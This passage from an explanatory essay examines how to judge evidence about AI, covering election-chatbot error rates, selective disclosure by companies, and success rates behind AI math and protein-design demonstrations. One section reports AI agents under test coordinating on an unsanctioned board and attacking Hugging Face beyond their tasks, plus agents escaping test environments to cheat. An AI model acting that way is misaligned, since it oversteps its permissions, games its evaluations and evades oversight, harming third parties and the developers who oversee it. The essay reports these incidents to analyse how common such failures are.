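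McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* and asked the companies about them. Anthropic said that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. Since most voters use the app or the website, this objection is about whether the tested answers represent the ones voters usually get. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, and OpenAI disputed some of the findings.

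Other planned tests that autumn produced quite different numbers. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026), published in *Time*, reported that nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026), published on the website Futurism, covered a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides and gave error rates "as high as 48 percent". The first figure counts a broader kind of failure than Gardner's, because an incomplete answer is not necessarily wrong, and the second is a maximum. A planned test fixes the selection of questions, but a journalist can still lead with the worst result, and many readers will remember it as the average.

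An error rate is also hard to judge without a comparison. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher whose students did as well with an ordinary search engine "would be ecstatic". For voting, the equivalent comparison is how often people get a deadline wrong when they look it up some other way. Researchers studying chatbots' election answers told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early for definite conclusions about accuracy or bias.

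### Dismissing a serious case

People who have learned to distrust headlines can make the opposite mistake, which LaBossiere calls a Reverse Spotlight. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A sceptic could point out that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in that test and that most had nothing to do with the attack.

Both facts are correct, and they come from the most detailed outside account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had two staff members and a contractor work at OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, even though they recognised that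 it was outside their assigned tasks.

So 58 percent of the agents on the board took part, but they were at most 3.5 percent of all the agents launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Most of the agents launched never found the board, so the 3.5 percent doesn't measure how likely an agent is to attack when it can. At the height of the episode, the vast majority of agents using the board were taking part. But the 58 percent comes from an unusual group, because the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were accidentally impossible.

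The 700 agents also influenced one another. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others, and of 30 agent runs that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to that agent. In an estimate of how often agents go wrong, 700 agents responding to the same messages are closer to one failure that spread than to 700 separate failures. The attack was still serious, in large part because the agents could work together.

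The incident is therefore strong evidence that such attacks can happen within a narrow class of cases. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised and attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, during a demanding hacking test where many agents had impossible tasks and could contact one another. This remains true even though thousands of other agents stayed out of it. But the attack doesn't show that a chatbot helping someone with a recipe is likely to do anything similar.

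Some evidence suggests that other developers' agents also cheat and escape. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR says Anthropic has reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR itself has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. These reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

### Failures that stay out of the news

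The public knows about many of these incidents only because a company chose to disclose them. News coverage usually makes failures look more common than they are, but a company's own publications can make them look rarer. If a company publishes every success but only one failure in ten, and 10 percent of the published cases are failures, then failures make up about 53 percent of all its cases. The formula that corrects for selection in news coverage also works here, but it raises the estimated failure rate.

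A review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives a real, if less drastic, example. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, with access to the internal version of the report. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a careful reader of the public report would have been too confident in that monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

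Companies can have legitimate reasons to withhold evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from helping other developers move faster. Outsiders still have to rely on METR's conclusions without seeing much of the supporting evidence.

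Publicity can also discourage disclosure. METR's investigators worried that writing about the Hugging Face attack might make companies less willing to let outsiders examine serious incidents. They acknowledge that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. If the public treats the company that discloses most as the one with the most failures, its competitors have a reason to disclose less. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. If companies also published how many agent runs they had monitored, and how closely, outsiders could begin to estimate a failure rate.

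## Judging demonstrations of what AI can do

When a company demonstrates an AI system, someone has usually chosen the task, the attempt and the moment to publish. Viewers see the shirt a robot folded but not the shirts it dropped. If failed attempts never become public, every published attempt is a success, whatever the true success rate.

A system that rarely succeeds can still produce an impressive demonstration if it gets enough tries. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

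1 − (1 − p)^k

If a system succeeds on 2 percent of attempts, 35 attempts give about an even chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts give about an 87 percent chance. Someone who shows only the successful attempt can make the system look as good as one that works every time.

Repeated attempts at one task are often not independent. A model might always solve 2 problems in a set of 100 and never solve the other 98. Its success rate across the set is 2 percent, but retrying any of the 98 will never work. Its owner can still demonstrate a success by trying many different problems and publishing one that worked.

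Mathematics provides the best evidence on this, because companies have publicised many AI proofs and mathematicians have asked about the failures. On 17 January, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote on social media that people whose AI tool gets nowhere on an open problem have little incentive to report it, and that the failures they do report are less likely to go viral (Tao, 2026). He recommended a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven record both successes and failures. On the problems left by Paul Erdős, the tools succeeded only one or two percent of the time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that figure alongside the latest success, which is more context than most such stories give.

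The problems AI solved were also unusual. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, Tao explains that it is easy to run AI unattended on many obscure problems, some of which turn out to have simple solutions.

### When a low success rate is enough

One or two percent of more than 600 open Erdős problems is still roughly 6 to 12 solutions, and Tao called the set of real AI contributions impressively large. Whether a low success rate is useful depends mostly on how much time and money it takes to check the answers. At 2 percent, a user needs 50 attempts on average for each success. If each attempt costs $10 and a computer checks the answer for almost nothing, a solution costs about $500. If an expert has to spend two days checking each answer, a solution takes 100 days of her time, and she might do better to work on the problem herself.

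In mathematics, wrong answers can be easy or hard to reject. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, makes wrong proofs easy to reject, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. In First Proof, a challenge that mathematicians set in early 2026, experts had to do much of the checking. The Sociable, a technology news site, reported that AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten problems and that only two held up. Tao later described the response to the challenge as chaotic, with many more plausible solutions than experts or automated tools could easily verify.

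Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose is worse off than either group. He gets one answer and may have no way to check it, so he needs a high success rate on the first attempt.

### What to ask of a demonstration

Six questions cover most of what a demonstration can leave out:

- How many attempts did it take, counting the failures?
- Who picked the task, and did they pick it before or after seeing the result?
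- What help did people give, such as breaking the task into steps or choosing among several answers?
- How much did it cost, including the failed attempts?
- Did anyone edit the output, or cut or speed up the video?
- How did the same system do on comparable tasks that the demonstration leaves out?

Some researchers answer most of these questions without being asked. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. The research group Epoch AI fixes the tasks in advance. It runs each model four times on each of a set of open problems, with a stated limit on how much text the model may produce, according to its *About FrontierMath* (2026). Because the number of tries is stated,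 readers can allow for it. A model with a 20 percent chance of success on each independent attempt would solve a problem at least once in four attempts about 59 percent of the time.

OpenAI disclosed less at first. In the summer of 2026 it published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, and said that each solution had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Willison remarked that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If it had tried 100 problems at that price, the ten solutions would have cost about $20,000 each. On 8 September Tao wrote that no clear line separated the problems AI could solve from those it couldn't. He attributed this partly to the speed of change and partly to AI companies' refusal to disclose negative results.

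Later that month, OpenAI announced that a new internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems (*Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*). The advisory group of mathematicians asked the profession how AI companies should release such work and got over 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that companies publish the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result. It also recommends that a company releasing many results at once explain how it chose the problems and say how many others of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve.

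A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. It said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer examined the 372 in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI counted 63 percent of them as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. The model therefore got a publishable result on about 9 percent of the problems it tried, and a full solution on about 6 percent. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45 percent. The larger set may have contained harder problems, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse. A success rate means little without a description of the tasks.

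The release gave only partial information about how the other results were produced. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, which leaves little room for human help along the way. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. But Leech and colleagues point out that one of the most striking results, a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure, so it may have taken far more computing. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten results.

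These were problems that mathematicians had left open, so nine percent is not as low as it may sound. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for human mathematicians, who seldom publish their failed attempts either.

### What one proof establishes

In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which two computer scientists had posed almost two decades earlier. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) says that its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run.

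Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, believed the proof before he had understood it himself, because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it and understood it (Aaronson 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). This fully establishes that an AI system proved the conjecture, and would do so even if the system had first failed on a thousand other problems.

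For the same reason, we can't tell from the proof how often AI solves the problems it attempts. PSI later set the system to work on related open problems, and a success rate would have to include those and any it tried earlier. It's also unclear how much we can conclude from the proof about the Anthropic model alone. Aaronson says he doesn't know how much PSI's own software contributed.

He was surprised not to find the conjecture among OpenAI's October results. "Surely they tried it", he wrote. If they did, it was one of roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI's model got no publishable result, and anyone who took that failure as a limit of AI would have been proved wrong within a month.

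### Ability and reliability

A demonstration is evidence that a system has some ability. Most people deciding whether to use the system need to know how often it succeeds on a specific kind of task.

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 models could design proteins, which usually takes specialised biology models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding across five targets, meaning that at least one new design stuck to each of five proteins. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that 35 of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory bound their target, or about 11 percent. The paper that introduced RFdiffusion, a specialised model, had reported 19 percent, but the two rates do not come from a side-by-side test.

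Specialised models had also supplied the amino acid sequences for GPT-6.2's designs and selected which ones to test. The 11 percent is therefore the success rate of a combined system after it had discarded the designs that looked worst. GPT-6 did much better at the easier job of rewriting parts of existing antibodies and similar proteins, where 70 percent of 182 sequences bound in one test and 66 percent of 272 in another. An 11 percent success rate is plenty for a laboratory that can screen hundreds of candidates, but far too low for a patient who needs the first design to work.

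An average can also hide large differences between tasks. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. A manager who had seen only the monitoring would overestimate how well the agents write that code. Researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, presumably favouring those they thought an agent could manage, so these success rates may not hold for the rest of their work.

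METR's time horizon is easy to misread in a similar way. It is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on its new, harder tasks. At that length a model fails as often as it succeeds, so it can't reliably do 27 hours' worth of a person's work. If a job consists of five such tasks in a row and nobody corrects the mistakes, the chance of completing all five is about 3 percent. Models are dependable only on much shorter tasks. When METR introduced the measure in 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour at 50 percent success but only about 15 minutes at 80 percent.

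Public models complete half of METR's 27-hour tasks, while OpenAI's agents completed less than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. Neither rate can substitute for the other, because METR's tasks are largely in software and have checkable answers, whereas OpenAI's were whatever its researchers needed done.

### Failures that mislead

People also underestimate AI because of a publicised failure. In February 2026 a question spread on social media: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? Many chatbots recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. The software company Opper then put the question to 53 models, and 11 answered correctly on a single try. When Opper asked each model ten times, only five were right every time, and GPT-5 was right seven times.

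So screenshots of GPT-5 getting it right and getting it wrong would both have been genuine. The test confirmed that the weakness was widespread, but it covered only one question, and a model that fails it may still write good software or prove theorems. In a survey of 10,000 people, about 72 percent chose the correct answer, which was to drive.

Even carefully measured evidence of failure also goes out of date. In January, when Tao gave the success rate of one or two percent, he added that the median Erdős problem was not yet within reach. That was a fair reading of the evidence at the time. By spring, Physics World was reporting that an amateur, Liam Price, had given GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of an Erdős problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 60 years, and had obtained a solution. OpenAI had also used AI to disprove Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in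 geometry.

The hundreds of October results followed, and then a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* on 25 November that the Riemann proof already felt like last week's news. OpenAI and Anthropic had since proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and OpenAI had settled how fast computers can in principle multiply large matrices. These successes make the January success rate on the Erdős problems useless as a description of current models, though they don't supply a new rate.

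Anyone who wants to cite an old failure can run the same prompt on a current model, preferably several times. Ten correct answers in a row would be encouraging, though a model that still fails a quarter of the time would get all ten right in about one of every 18 such tests.
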